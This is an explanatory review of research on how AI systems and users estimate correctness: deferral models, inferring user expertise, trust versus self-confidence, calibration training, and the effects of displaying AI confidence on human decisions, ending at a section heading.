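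Both approaches suit education better than most professional decisions. A school can estimate a question's difficulty from the hundreds of students who have answered it, and teachers have already divided the subject into skills. A doctor's next patient is new to everyone, so software would have to predict the case's difficulty from its features, which again requires deciding which cases are similar.

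### Adapting to a new person from a few examples

Research on learning to defer studies the same estimate in AI systems that decide, for each case, whether to answer or pass it to a person. The best rule is to pass the case on when the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right. Users make the same comparison when they use a shared confidence scale.

Earlier systems learned this rule for specific people, so a hospital would have had to retrain its system whenever a new doctor joined. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one system on many people and lets it adapt to a newcomer. The newcomer supplies a context set, which contains cases with known answers and her own answers to them. A radiologist could produce one by diagnosing a few old cases before her shift.

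The researchers tested two ways of using the context set. One starts with a model of the average person and trains it a little further on the newcomer's answers. The other uses a neural network to summarise all her answers, with an attention mechanism that gives more weight to answers on cases similar to the current one. These weights resemble the distance weights in Ma and colleagues' formula, except that the network learns from data which similarities matter.

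Both versions did better than a system based only on the average person, and the summarising network did best. The advantage was largest when people had different strengths and shrank as their strengths became more similar. If everybody is good at the same things, the average describes each person well and a context set adds little.

These people were simulated, however. In the test with photographs of skin lesions, each simulated expert was always right about one type of lesion. On the others, the expert gave the right answer with a fixed probability and otherwise guessed at random. Real doctors' mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern. The context sets contained 50 answers for the everyday images and traffic signs and 140 for the skin lesions, which is a lot to ask of a busy specialist. The method also assumes that the newcomer comes from the same population as the people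 in the training data and that her skill doesn't change.

Without a context set, the model of the average person stays unchanged and gives a new user a sensible starting estimate. The summarising network, also without one, assigned nearly 99% of cases to the AI. Tailor and colleagues consider this a safe default, but an advice system that worked the same way would tell almost every new user to follow the AI, including those who know more than it does.

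A deferral system can also make good choices without producing a usable probability, since it only has to identify whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right. Tailor and colleagues note that one way of training such systems, called one-vs-all, estimates the person's chance of being right better than the method used for their main results. One-vs-all would therefore be the more natural choice for a shared scale.

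Later work has tried to reduce how much data each person must supply. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a model that uses a few of a person's past decisions to predict their answers to many other cases, then uses the predicted answers as additional training data. Like Ma and colleagues' decision tree, it fills in answers the person never gave, and errors in those answers carry over into the estimate.

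*L2CU* (2026) tested joint decisions by an AI and real annotators who were not in the AI's training data. Its published breakdown allows a rough comparison with Ma and colleagues' second test. When only the annotator or only the AI was right, the joint decision was right 96% and 93% of the time for two sets of annotations of everyday photographs, 92% for images of clothing and 74% for images of colon tissue. These cases made up between 6% and 21% of the total. The high figures may be partly due to easy tasks, since most people can recognise a photograph of a ship, and the medical images gave the lowest result.

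### Estimating skill from conversations

A chatbot user often leaves no set of answers to score, so several researchers have asked whether a language model can judge a user's expertise from what they write.

*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to rate users' expertise on a five-point scale in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It rated 63.9% of them as novices and 1.6% as experts. Human readers checked the ratings, but the users never took a test, so the ratings measure how expert they sounded. An expert who asks a short, plain question may well sound like a novice.

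In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025) collected 515 conversations in which people used a chatbot to look for a product, such as a bicycle or a camera. They first tested each participant by having them judge 30 factual statements about that type of product. They called the bottom fifth of scorers novices and the top fifth experts, then asked language models to sort people into three levels of expertise from the conversations alone.

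The best model was right 52.4% of the time and the worst 21.3%. Since about 60% of participants were in the middle group by definition, a program that always answered "intermediate" would have been right more often than any of the models. Experts mentioned an average of 9.0 specific product features per conversation, compared with 6.8 for novices, and wrote slightly longer messages. But these differences are small compared with how much people vary in talkativeness and writing style. The researchers also list language proficiency as a confounding factor, so such a system could underrate a knowledgeable user who is writing in a second language.

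Self-rated expertise predicted success no better and was only weakly related to the test scores. People who called themselves novices found the intended product more often (44.4%) than those who called themselves experts (36.4%), which Kostric and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Grouped by test score, experts did better than novices, as expected (40.4% versus 35.9%). With 515 conversations in total, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

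Asking users about their expertise may work better than inferring it from what they write. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o the same question five times and had it guess the asker's level each time. The guesses were often inconsistent, or the model answered that the level couldn't be determined. This is to be expected, because anyone can paste in a question full of technical terms. Their system, PASSING, instead asks users what they know and how they reason, with an average of 1.2 questions per conversation. In tests with human participants, it correctly identified which of five levels a user had in 56% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 20% for a method that relied on earlier conversations.

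But the participants were role-playing. The researchers assigned each of them a level and a list of the concepts someone at that level would know. The experiment therefore shows that a short exchange can reveal which concepts a person is using, but measuring how much a real person knows is harder.

To turn a label such as "intermediate" into a correctness likelihood on a shared scale, a developer would also have to find out how often users with that label are right on the task. If intermediates are right 65% of the time and experts 70%, even perfect labels would do little to help a user choose between her answer and the AI's.

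### What can make the estimate wrong

All of these methods need cases with known right answers. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if she grants the loan, so her record provides little information about the people she turned down. Ma and colleagues' method can avoid this problem because it needs only her answers and a separate set of cases with known outcomes, not the outcomes of her own decisions. But if that set contains only granted loans, it also provides little information about rejected applicants.

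If a user had an AI's help on past tasks, her record may reflect the AI's accuracy as well as her own. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own and the AI is right 90% of the time. If she copies its answer in half of her cases, chosen at random, her record will show 75%. The system would then overestimate her unaided accuracy when she has to decide whether to overrule it.

Working alone and working with an AI also appear to draw on different abilities. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann, who used item response theory to estimate both abilities for each person. A model with two abilities fitted the data clearly better than a model with one. People who were better at understanding what others are thinking tended to do better with the AI, but not alone. A high score in joint work is therefore weak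 evidence that someone can answer correctly without help. The remedy is to record the user's answer before she sees the AI's, at least in some cases.

A user's skill can also change. Ma and colleagues assumed that participants' rules stayed the same over the final 20 profiles. That is reasonable for a short session without feedback, but they say a fixed model is not enough for long-term use. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) models changes in skill among people solving logic puzzles. The model infers each person's initial ability from accuracy and response time, then estimates how much that ability changed and relates the change to how much of the work they did independently.

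A simpler way to follow changing skill is to give old answers less weight, but the developer then gives up precision to keep the estimate up to date. If each answer counts 10% less than the one after it, even an endless record gives only as much precision as about 19 equally weighted answers. For a user who is right 70% of the time, the margin of error would never fall below about 20 percentage points in either direction.

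A user's chance of being right is hardest to estimate for unusual cases. Ma and colleagues found that a limited set of rules doesn't cover every profile, and that some people decide by intuition and can't state their rules. Their method was also built for profiles with five simple attributes. Texts or images would need another measure of similarity, and the researchers don't know whether the method can model domain experts. When there are few similar past tasks, the system should report a wide range, or give the average for comparable users and note that it isn't based on the user's own record.

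### Consent and access to the estimate

Estimating a user's chance of being right means judging a named person's competence. Palta and colleagues worked with anonymised conversations that only the researchers could read. A shared confidence scale can't rely on anonymity in the same way, because the system has to link a user's past record to the person it is advising.

Systems that infer skill from ordinary conversation also raise a question about consent. *ProfiLLM* (2025) presents a method that continuously estimates a chatbot user's knowledge of IT security without questionnaires or tests. This spares the user some effort, but she may not notice that she is being assessed. PASSING asks its questions openly, and Cao and Huang trained it with simulated users who could refuse to answer. The user would still have to be told that her reply affects how the system rates her.

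Users can react badly to the estimate. When Ma and colleagues showed participants an estimate of their own chance of being right next to the AI's, 23% doubted the estimate and 25% ignored it. One participant objected that the AI didn't know him and was only guessing. Another 8% became less confident when they saw a low number. A wrong estimate may lead a doctor to stick to a wrong diagnosis if it is too high, or to give up a right one if it is too low.

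Ma and colleagues recommend explaining to users how the estimate works and how uncertain it is. They also suggest leaving out exact percentages and using the estimate without showing it, for example to decide whether the user or the AI answers first. This avoids false precision, but a user who never sees the estimate can't point out that it is wrong. The editable rules are better in this respect, even though they hardly improved the predictions, because they let the user see what the system assumes about her and change it.

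## How can a user's felt confidence be inferred, and can it be corrected?

How sure a person feels affects what she does with an AI's answer, even when the feeling is wrong. A user who is right 80% of the time but feels only 55% sure may abandon her answer for one from an AI that is right 70% of the time. A good estimate of how likely she is to be right won't prevent this unless it changes how sure she feels or how she acts on that feeling.

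### Trust and self-confidence as rivals

*Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (Lee and Moray, 1994) reports a study of people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could leave parts of the plant to automatic controllers or take over by hand. In general, they used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and they took over when the opposite was true. Some operators also leaned towards manual or automatic control regardless of their trust and confidence ratings.

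*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a simulated AI assistant. The 240 participants each did ten trials of checking grammar, ten of planning trips and ten of answering questions about pictures. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the right answer. They also rated their confidence in their own ability and the AI's chance of being right next time, both from 0 to 100. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

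Both ratings predicted the next choice when the researchers put them in the same model. In that model, a 20-point drop in self-confidence raises the odds of handing over the task by about 36%, so someone with an even chance of doing so would move to about 58%. Belief in the AI had a somewhat larger effect in the opposite direction. One would expect roughly equal and opposite effects if people go by the difference between the two, as Lee and Moray's operators did.

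However, the model mixes differences between people with changes in the same person, so it doesn't show that raising one user's self-confidence by 20 points would have this effect. Self-confidence before the first trial of a task did not significantly predict the first choice, but that estimate was imprecise.

### What behaviour reveals

Asking for a rating before every decision interrupts the work. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Are You Really Sure?* that future systems could instead infer confidence from behaviour such as hesitation. People usually take longer over choices they are less sure of, but they may also be slow because the text is long, they took a phone call or they read carefully. Software would at least have to compare a user's response time with her usual time on similar cases.

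A user who changes her answer before seeing the AI's probably doubted her first one. A change after she has seen the AI's answer is harder to interpret, since she may have switched because she doubted herself or because she trusted the AI.

Past delegation is ambiguous for the same reason. In the model by Biswas and colleagues, a 20-point drop in self-confidence and a 16-point rise in the perceived accuracy of the AI change the odds of delegation by the same amount. An observer who sees only that a user is delegating more can't tell which of the two happened.

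Users may accept wrong advice because they underrate themselves or because they overrate the AI, and the remedies differ. A user who underrates herself may benefit from seeing how often she was right on similar cases, while one who overrates the AI needs evidence of its mistakes. In experiments, researchers often blame excessive trust alone, and Ma and colleagues argue that this overlooks low self-confidence. A developer can partly distinguish the two causes by checking how a user behaves without an AI. If she also skips questions or asks a colleague then, self-doubt is the more likely explanation.

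### Estimating both at once

*A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-Confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) estimates a person's trust and self-confidence together. The model treats each as either high or low, which gives four possible states. Nobody can observe the state directly, so the model infers it from the person's behaviour and self-reports. It also includes the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

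An invented example combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose all four states are equally likely at first, and the second column gives the probability that a user hands over a task in each state. One user hands over a task, then reports low self-confidence. People in her position make that report 80% of the time when their self-confidence is low and 20% of the time when it is high.

| State | Chance of handing over | Probability after she hands over | Probability after her report |
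|---|---|---|---|
| High trust, low self-confidence | 90% | 45% | 58% |
| High trust, high self-confidence | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Low trust, low self-confidence | 50% | 25% | 32% |
| Low trust, high self-confidence | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Given only the handover, low self-confidence and high trust each have a probability of 70%. The report raises the probability of low self-confidence to 90%. Because low self-confidence already explains much of her behaviour, the probability of high trust falls to 66%.

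A model like this needs self-reports to separate the two feelings, at least while developers are fitting it. Developers can check its estimates only against self-reports, because there is no independent record of what someone felt. A two-level estimate is also too coarse for a shared confidence scale, where the user may need to compare 70% with 75%.

### Predicting the choice instead of the feeling

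A system doesn't need to separate a user's trust in the AI from their self-confidence if it only has to predict whether they will rely on the AI. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes Pred-RC, a system that uses this prediction to decide when to show the AI's confidence. Pred-RC is meant to show it less often because constant cues can annoy people, especially when a robot speaks them aloud, and people may stop paying attention to them.

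For each task, Pred-RC works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in the history of the collaboration, including earlier tasks, the cues shown, who did each task, and whether the user's own answers matched the AI's.
2. It predicts how likely the user is to hand over the current task if she sees the AI's confidence, and how likely if she doesn't.
3. The system compares both predictions with the AI's chance of success.
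4. It shows the cue if doing so would bring her likelihood of handing over closer to that chance by more than a set margin.

In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the participant would hand over the task with the cue, and a 34.9% chance without it. The cue would narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of a handover from 50.5 to 19.7 points, so the system showed it. The participant chose the AI, which was right.

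The tasks were CAPTCHAs, images of distorted characters that participants could read themselves or leave to the AI. The AI read half of the images correctly overall, but its accuracy ranged from 90% on one style of image to zero on two others. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the network on the choices of 151 people, who each worked through 60 images and saw cues at random. The network predicted 81.6% of choices correctly in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training.

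The researchers then tested Pred-RC with 52 new people. They scored the decisions with an F-score, which is high when people hand over most of the images the AI can read and few of the others. As the cues became rarer, scores fell when the cues appeared at random but hardly changed with Pred-RC, and this difference was statistically significant. However, the people with random cues came from the earlier data collection, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two methods.

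Pred-RC can fail when its network gives too little weight to recent events. One participant watched the AI fail on three images and started reading the images himself. The network still predicted a 96% chance that he would choose the AI on the fifth image, with or without the cue, and the system gave no cue. He read the image himself, although the AI would have been right. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network had learned to associate blue backgrounds with reliance, because the AI was good at images of that style.

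The larger limitation is that Pred-RC doesn't account for the user's ability. Participants were right on 84.4% of the images they answered themselves. Suppose a user has an 84% chance of reading an image correctly and the AI has a 70% chance. Pred-RC is designed to move her likelihood of choosing the AI towards 70%. If that worked across many such images, she would be right on 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 84% = 74% of them, compared with 84% if she answered them all herself. Two participants said they used the AI when they were unsure of their own answers, which can be sensible even if the AI isn't very reliable. To support that choice, a system would need both the user's and the AI's chances of being right, as on a shared confidence scale.

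### Self-confidence while working with a language model

During longer tasks, a user's self-confidence can change from one request to the next. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) followed 302 people who had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words. Participants could ask GPT-4.1 for help as often as they liked. Before each new prompt, they rated from 1 to 7 their confidence that they could complete the task on their own, which the researchers call self-efficacy, and their trust in the model to support them.

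On average, self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. Participants took an average of 4.67 turns, so each change adds up to about half a point over a typical session. But individuals varied widely. Self-efficacy stayed roughly stable for 57% of participants, while 27% ended at least two points below where they started. Another 11% dropped by at least two points and then recovered. All three groups started at about 6, so the initial rating didn't predict who would lose confidence.

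Participants whose self-efficacy fell made a larger share of requests for direct edits than those who stayed stable. Those who recovered asked for feedback on their writing more often than those who didn't. A series of editing requests might be a sign of falling self-efficacy, but the study doesn't show which came first. Someone who feels less capable may ask the model to rewrite her text, or seeing the rewritten text may make her feel less capable.

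It is also unclear how much of the decline the model caused. No group wrote without it, so the time limit or the essay's difficulty could have lowered self-efficacy too. The first rating covered academic writing in general and the later ones covered only this essay, which may have added to the drop. Park and colleagues didn't test whether the participants could have written the essay alone, so the lower ratings may have been more accurate than the original ones.

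Giving the ratings may have changed some people's behaviour. About 19% of participants said it distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices.

### Three ways to correct felt confidence

Ma and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Who Should I Trust*, ran three income-prediction experiments to test whether correcting people's self-confidence improves their decisions. In the first, 94 people judged 20 profiles. For each profile, they gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles.

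Participants with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) made more wrong decisions both when the AI was right (correlation 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Differences in skill probably explain part of this correlation. If two people both feel 80% sure, the one who knows less has a larger gap between confidence and accuracy, and she will also make more mistakes whatever the AI suggests.

The second experiment compared three correction methods with a control group. The 241 participants worked without an AI, so its suggestions couldn't influence their confidence.

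| Method | What participants did | Calibration compared with control | Accuracy compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the Opposite | Before rating their confidence, named features that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong | Better | Better |
| Thinking in Bets | Staked up to 10 coins on each answer | No significant difference | Better |
| Calibration Status Feedback | Practised on 20 profiles with feedback on their answers and confidence | Better | Better |

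Betting helped people answer correctly without significantly improving their calibration, so accuracy and calibration can improve separately. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stakes, at five cents for ten coins, may have been too small.

The betting rule has a second weakness. Participants won or lost the amount they staked, so a stake of *s* coins on an answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected gain of

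$$sp - s(1 - p) = s(2p - 1)$$

This is positive whenever *p* is above 50%, so staking all ten coins is the most profitable choice whether the participant is 55% or 95% sure. Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a language model with a different kind of reward, which is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right. A betting method with a rule of that kind might work better with people too.

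Thinking of the opposite needs no data on past correctness, but participants found it more complex and mentally demanding than the other methods. They had no such complaints about feedback, though it requires an extra practice session and cases with known answers. The control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than either of these two groups did, even though it was less accurate. Asking users whether they are well calibrated is therefore a poor way to find out who needs help.

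The feedback method also has a flaw in how it labels single practice answers. It labels a participant overconfident if she was wrong with high confidence, and underconfident if she was right with low confidence. The AI in the first experiment averaged 60% confidence on ten profiles and got six right, and averaged 90% on the other ten and got nine right. Its confidence matched its accuracy, but a person with the same record would be labeled underconfident six times and overconfident once. If she then raised her 60% ratings, she would become overconfident. The summary at the end of practice is a better guide because it compares average confidence with accuracy over many answers.

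### Which gains reached the final decision

In the third experiment, 57 people received the practice session with feedback and 60 didn't. Both groups then answered 20 profiles on their own, saw the AI's answer and confidence for each, and made a final decision.

| Measure | Group with feedback compared with the other |
|---|---|
| ECE of self-confidence | Lower |
| Following whichever party was more confident after a disagreement | More often |
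| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | Higher |
| Final accuracy | Higher |
| Wrong final decisions when the AI was right | Fewer |
| Wrong final decisions when the AI was wrong | No significant difference |
| Final accuracy on profiles where the two had disagreed | No significant difference |

Final accuracy improved, but mostly because participants gave better answers before they saw the AI's. The feedback group was already right on 78% of profiles at that point, and its final accuracy was not significantly higher. The experiment also found no significant gain in accuracy after a disagreement, which is the most direct test of whether people choose better between their own answer and the AI's. Participants did make fewer wrong decisions when the AI was right, but this could also come from better first answers, since a participant who already agrees with a correct AI has no reason to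 reject its answer.

The first answers may have improved because the feedback group got practice from seeing the right answers to 20 extra profiles, not because its confidence was better calibrated. In the second experiment, though, the other two methods raised accuracy without revealing any answers, so people may also have thought more carefully.

By following the more confident party, the feedback group made fewer errors than the group without feedback on the 13 of 20 profiles where the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors on the other seven. Going by confidence inevitably leads to some errors, since even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes sure of a wrong answer. The problem is larger if the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated, so Ma and colleagues recommend checking the AI's calibration before correcting the user's.

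### The follow-up on thinking styles

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, tested a similar feedback method and asked whether its results depend on how people think. They used questionnaires to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mentally demanding activities, and actively open-minded thinking, which is the tendency to weigh evidence that contradicts one's own view.

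In the first study, 128 people predicted incomes for 20 profiles and received feedback after each answer. Participants counted as well calibrated if their average confidence was within five points of their accuracy. By that standard, 116 were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident. Neither trait made a significant difference to accuracy or ECE.

Twenty answers are too few to classify one person reliably. Someone who always says 60%, and is right 60% of the time in the long run, would fall within the five-point limit in only about half of 20-answer sessions. But chance would produce about as many underconfident people as overconfident ones, so it can't explain a result of 116 to one.

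In the second study, 159 people did the same practice with feedback and also received a summary showing whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then answered 20 more profiles in three groups of 53. One group worked alone. Another answered first and then saw the AI's answer and confidence. The third received a form of assistance adapted to each person's practice results.

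| Group | Accuracy during practice | Accuracy afterwards | Overconfident during practice | Overconfident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 42 of 53 | 44 of 53 |
| AI after the first answer | 62.9% | 70.3% | 49 of 53 | 25 of 53 |
| Adapted assistance | 60.7% | 67.1% | 49 of 53 | 34 of 53 |

The people who worked alone were neither more accurate nor better calibrated after the practice than during it, even though they knew they were overconfident. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ma and colleagues, because Cau and Spano had no group without feedback, and their participants may already have adjusted their confidence during practice. Their result does show that overconfidence remained common after 20 rounds of feedback and a personal summary.

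The choice of profiles may also explain part of the difference in accuracy. Cau and Spano used equal numbers of people above and below the income limit. Ma and colleagues tried to preserve the distribution of the original data, in which most people earn less than the limit. If their 20 profiles had the same imbalance, participants could have learned from feedback to answer "no" more often.

People who saw the AI's answer after giving their own became more accurate, and their expected calibration error was significantly lower than that of the group without an AI. Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive agreement with the AI's answers and confidence. Among the overconfident participants in this group, final decisions matched the AI's 88% of the time and were wrong in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The whole group was 70.3% accurate, below the 75% they would have reached by always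 following the AI. The improvement in their confidence reports probably came from copying a well-calibrated source rather than from learning to judge themselves.

The ECE figures in this study should be read with some caution, because the averages in the paper's text and table disagree and because calculating ECE from only 20 answers inflates it. A perfectly calibrated person who gave four answers at each of five confidence levels from 55% to 95% would still have an ECE of about 0.16 on average, by chance. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than any single value.

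Adapting the assistance gave no significant advantage over showing everyone the AI's answer after they had given their own. The same rule applied to 46 of the 53 participants, so the assistance varied little between people. These 46 were overconfident and, on average, at least as sure as the AI. The system showed them the AI's high-confidence answers immediately and its low-confidence answers only after they had answered themselves.

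In the second set of profiles, participants with more actively open-minded thinking were more accurate, though the result was only just significant, and their ECE was not significantly better. Those with a high need for cognition estimated their overall accuracy to be higher, but they weren't more accurate. A user's enjoyment of hard thinking therefore doesn't justify taking her confidence at face value.

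## Does stating the AI's confidence help people trust the right answers?

Many interfaces show only the AI's confidence, such as "90%" next to its answer or "I'm not sure" in front of it, and leave the user to estimate her own confidence. This can affect what she believes about the AI, which of its answers she follows, and how often her final decision is right. These effects need separate evidence, because a user may correctly doubt an answer without having a better one.

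### Following the AI when it is sure

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 people an income-prediction task like the one in Ma and colleagues' experiments, with the same limit of 50,000 dollars a year and eight attributes in each profile. To give participants some of an expert's knowledge, the researchers also showed them how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than the limit.

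Each participant judged 20 practice profiles with feedback and then 40 more. Those 40 included eight from each of five levels of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants answered first, saw some information about the AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. They earned five cents for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, expressed as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's accuracy.

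In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who didn't see the AI's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it switched much more often when the AI was more than 80% confident, but not when its confidence was lower. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. The researchers call this trust calibration, but they measured only whether people relied on the AI, not what they believed about it.

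In a follow-up with nine people, the researchers replaced the confidence score with a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. Reliance then no longer followed the AI's confidence, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Confidence scores don't always have much effect either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the model's confidence in individual predictions hardly affected trust, while its overall accuracy mattered more.

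### Why the final decisions did not improve

Participants who saw the AI's confidence did not give significantly more accurate final answers than those who didn't. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but Zhang and colleagues give a good reason to expect little or none. The profiles that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the AI's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so the score had few disagreements to help resolve. When its confidence was low, people's own answers were no better than the AI's.

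A low confidence score doesn't show whether the user's own answer is more likely to be right, which is also Ma and colleagues' objection to thresholds. In the experiment, people were right on 65% of the profiles and the AI on 75%. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence, so the score alone never gave them a good reason to overrule it. They could have done better than the AI only by recognising the profiles on which they knew more.

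The researchers tried to give some participants such an advantage by telling them that the AI didn't know the person's marital status. This didn't significantly change how much they relied on the AI. The extra fact probably helped little, since leaving it out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

Accuracy can also improve when people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share *q* of its disagreements with the user. If she follows it in a share *f* of them, without knowing which ones it has right, her accuracy in those disagreements is

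$$fq + (1 - f)(1 - q)$$

Whenever *q* is above one half, she does better by following the AI more often. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which an AI detected deceptive texts with 87% accuracy and people with 51%. Information about the AI made people accept its answers more often, whether right or wrong, and their accuracy rose. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a display helps people trust the right answers, unless the experiment also reports how often people relied on right answers and on wrong ones.

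### What people infer when they see no number

Chatbots usually give an answer and an explanation without a confidence score, so users have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgments with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

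The researchers call the difference in calibration error between people's estimates and the model's confidence the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had a much higher calibration error, mainly because they thought the models were right more often than they were. People also discriminated only slightly better than chance:

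| Model and type of question | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore contained information about their likely errors that people could not get from the text. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers.

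The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expect a model to be right 80% of the time would be far off on such questions but could be close on easier ones. The choice of questions affects the discrimination gap less, because that gap doesn't depend on the overall level of trust. However, newer models may express doubt differently in their explanations.

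### The effects of wording and length

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The wording strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure".

People were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words) than when it was short (24 to 34 words). They were least confident when they saw only the answer and the statement of certainty. But long explanations did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A developer who lengthens an explanation may therefore raise trust in a wrong answer as much as in a right one.

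The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, though they didn't show people a system that worked this way. Each question had appeared with different wordings for different participants, so they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In those ratings, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were smaller than with ordinary explanations.

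This is reasonable evidence that matched wording improves people's beliefs, but the effect in real use could be larger or smaller. Participants had seen "sure" and "not sure" attached to answers regardless of the model's confidence, so they had no reason to learn that the words were informative.

Although matched wording improved participants' beliefs, it did not make the answers they chose on the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across the experiments, participants agreed with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment, people could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to choose a better one.

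### Confidence that is too high or too low

An inaccurate confidence score can do harm even if an accurate one brings little benefit. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to say whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision.

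Two experiments each had 126 participants. In the first, participants received no information about the AI's calibration. In the second, the researchers told participants before ten practice photos whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. The researchers also told them after each photo whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice how accurate the AI had been. The table shows what participants did on the next 30 photos.

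| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Advice adopted, told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed its underconfidence. Yet the overconfident AI led people to follow more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Both groups' accuracy improved significantly less than that of the group with accurate scores. All three groups reported similar trust in the AI, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the problem.

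People who saw the accurate scores seem to have done better than the AI alone. On these photos, people without help were right about 65% of the time. If the participants started near that level, a gain of 12 points took them to about 77%, compared with the AI's 70%. So people and the AI may have made different mistakes, unlike in the income experiment. Li and colleagues showed that accurate scores are better than inaccurate ones, but they had no group that saw the AI's answers without a score, so they couldn't test whether accurate scores are better than none.

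*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference with labels instead of percentages. Its 184 participants solved 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI marked as high, medium or low confidence. Half of the suggestions were right. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the eight puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points on the seven where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

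The researchers also found that low AI confidence made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow right advice. They measured both errors by comparing the odds of a bad outcome with the odds of a good one. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the measure for giving up the right answer was 0.14 if the AI's confidence was low and 0.46 if it was high. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, the measure for keeping the wrong answer was 5.96 if the AI's confidence was low and 0.53 if it was high.

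Fregosi and colleagues describe the two sets of puzzles as calibrated and miscalibrated, but a single answer can't show whether an AI is calibrated. The experiment is closer to a test of discrimination, because it shows how much people gain when the label correctly signals whether an answer is right, and how much of that gain disappears when the label is misleading. Every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty or learning may explain part of the result.

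Participants' ratings of how useful the advice was depended more on how sure the AI sounded than on whether its confidence label was justified. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with justified labels scored 2.21, compared with 2.09 for advice with unjustified labels.

### When users know that the AI is miscalibrated

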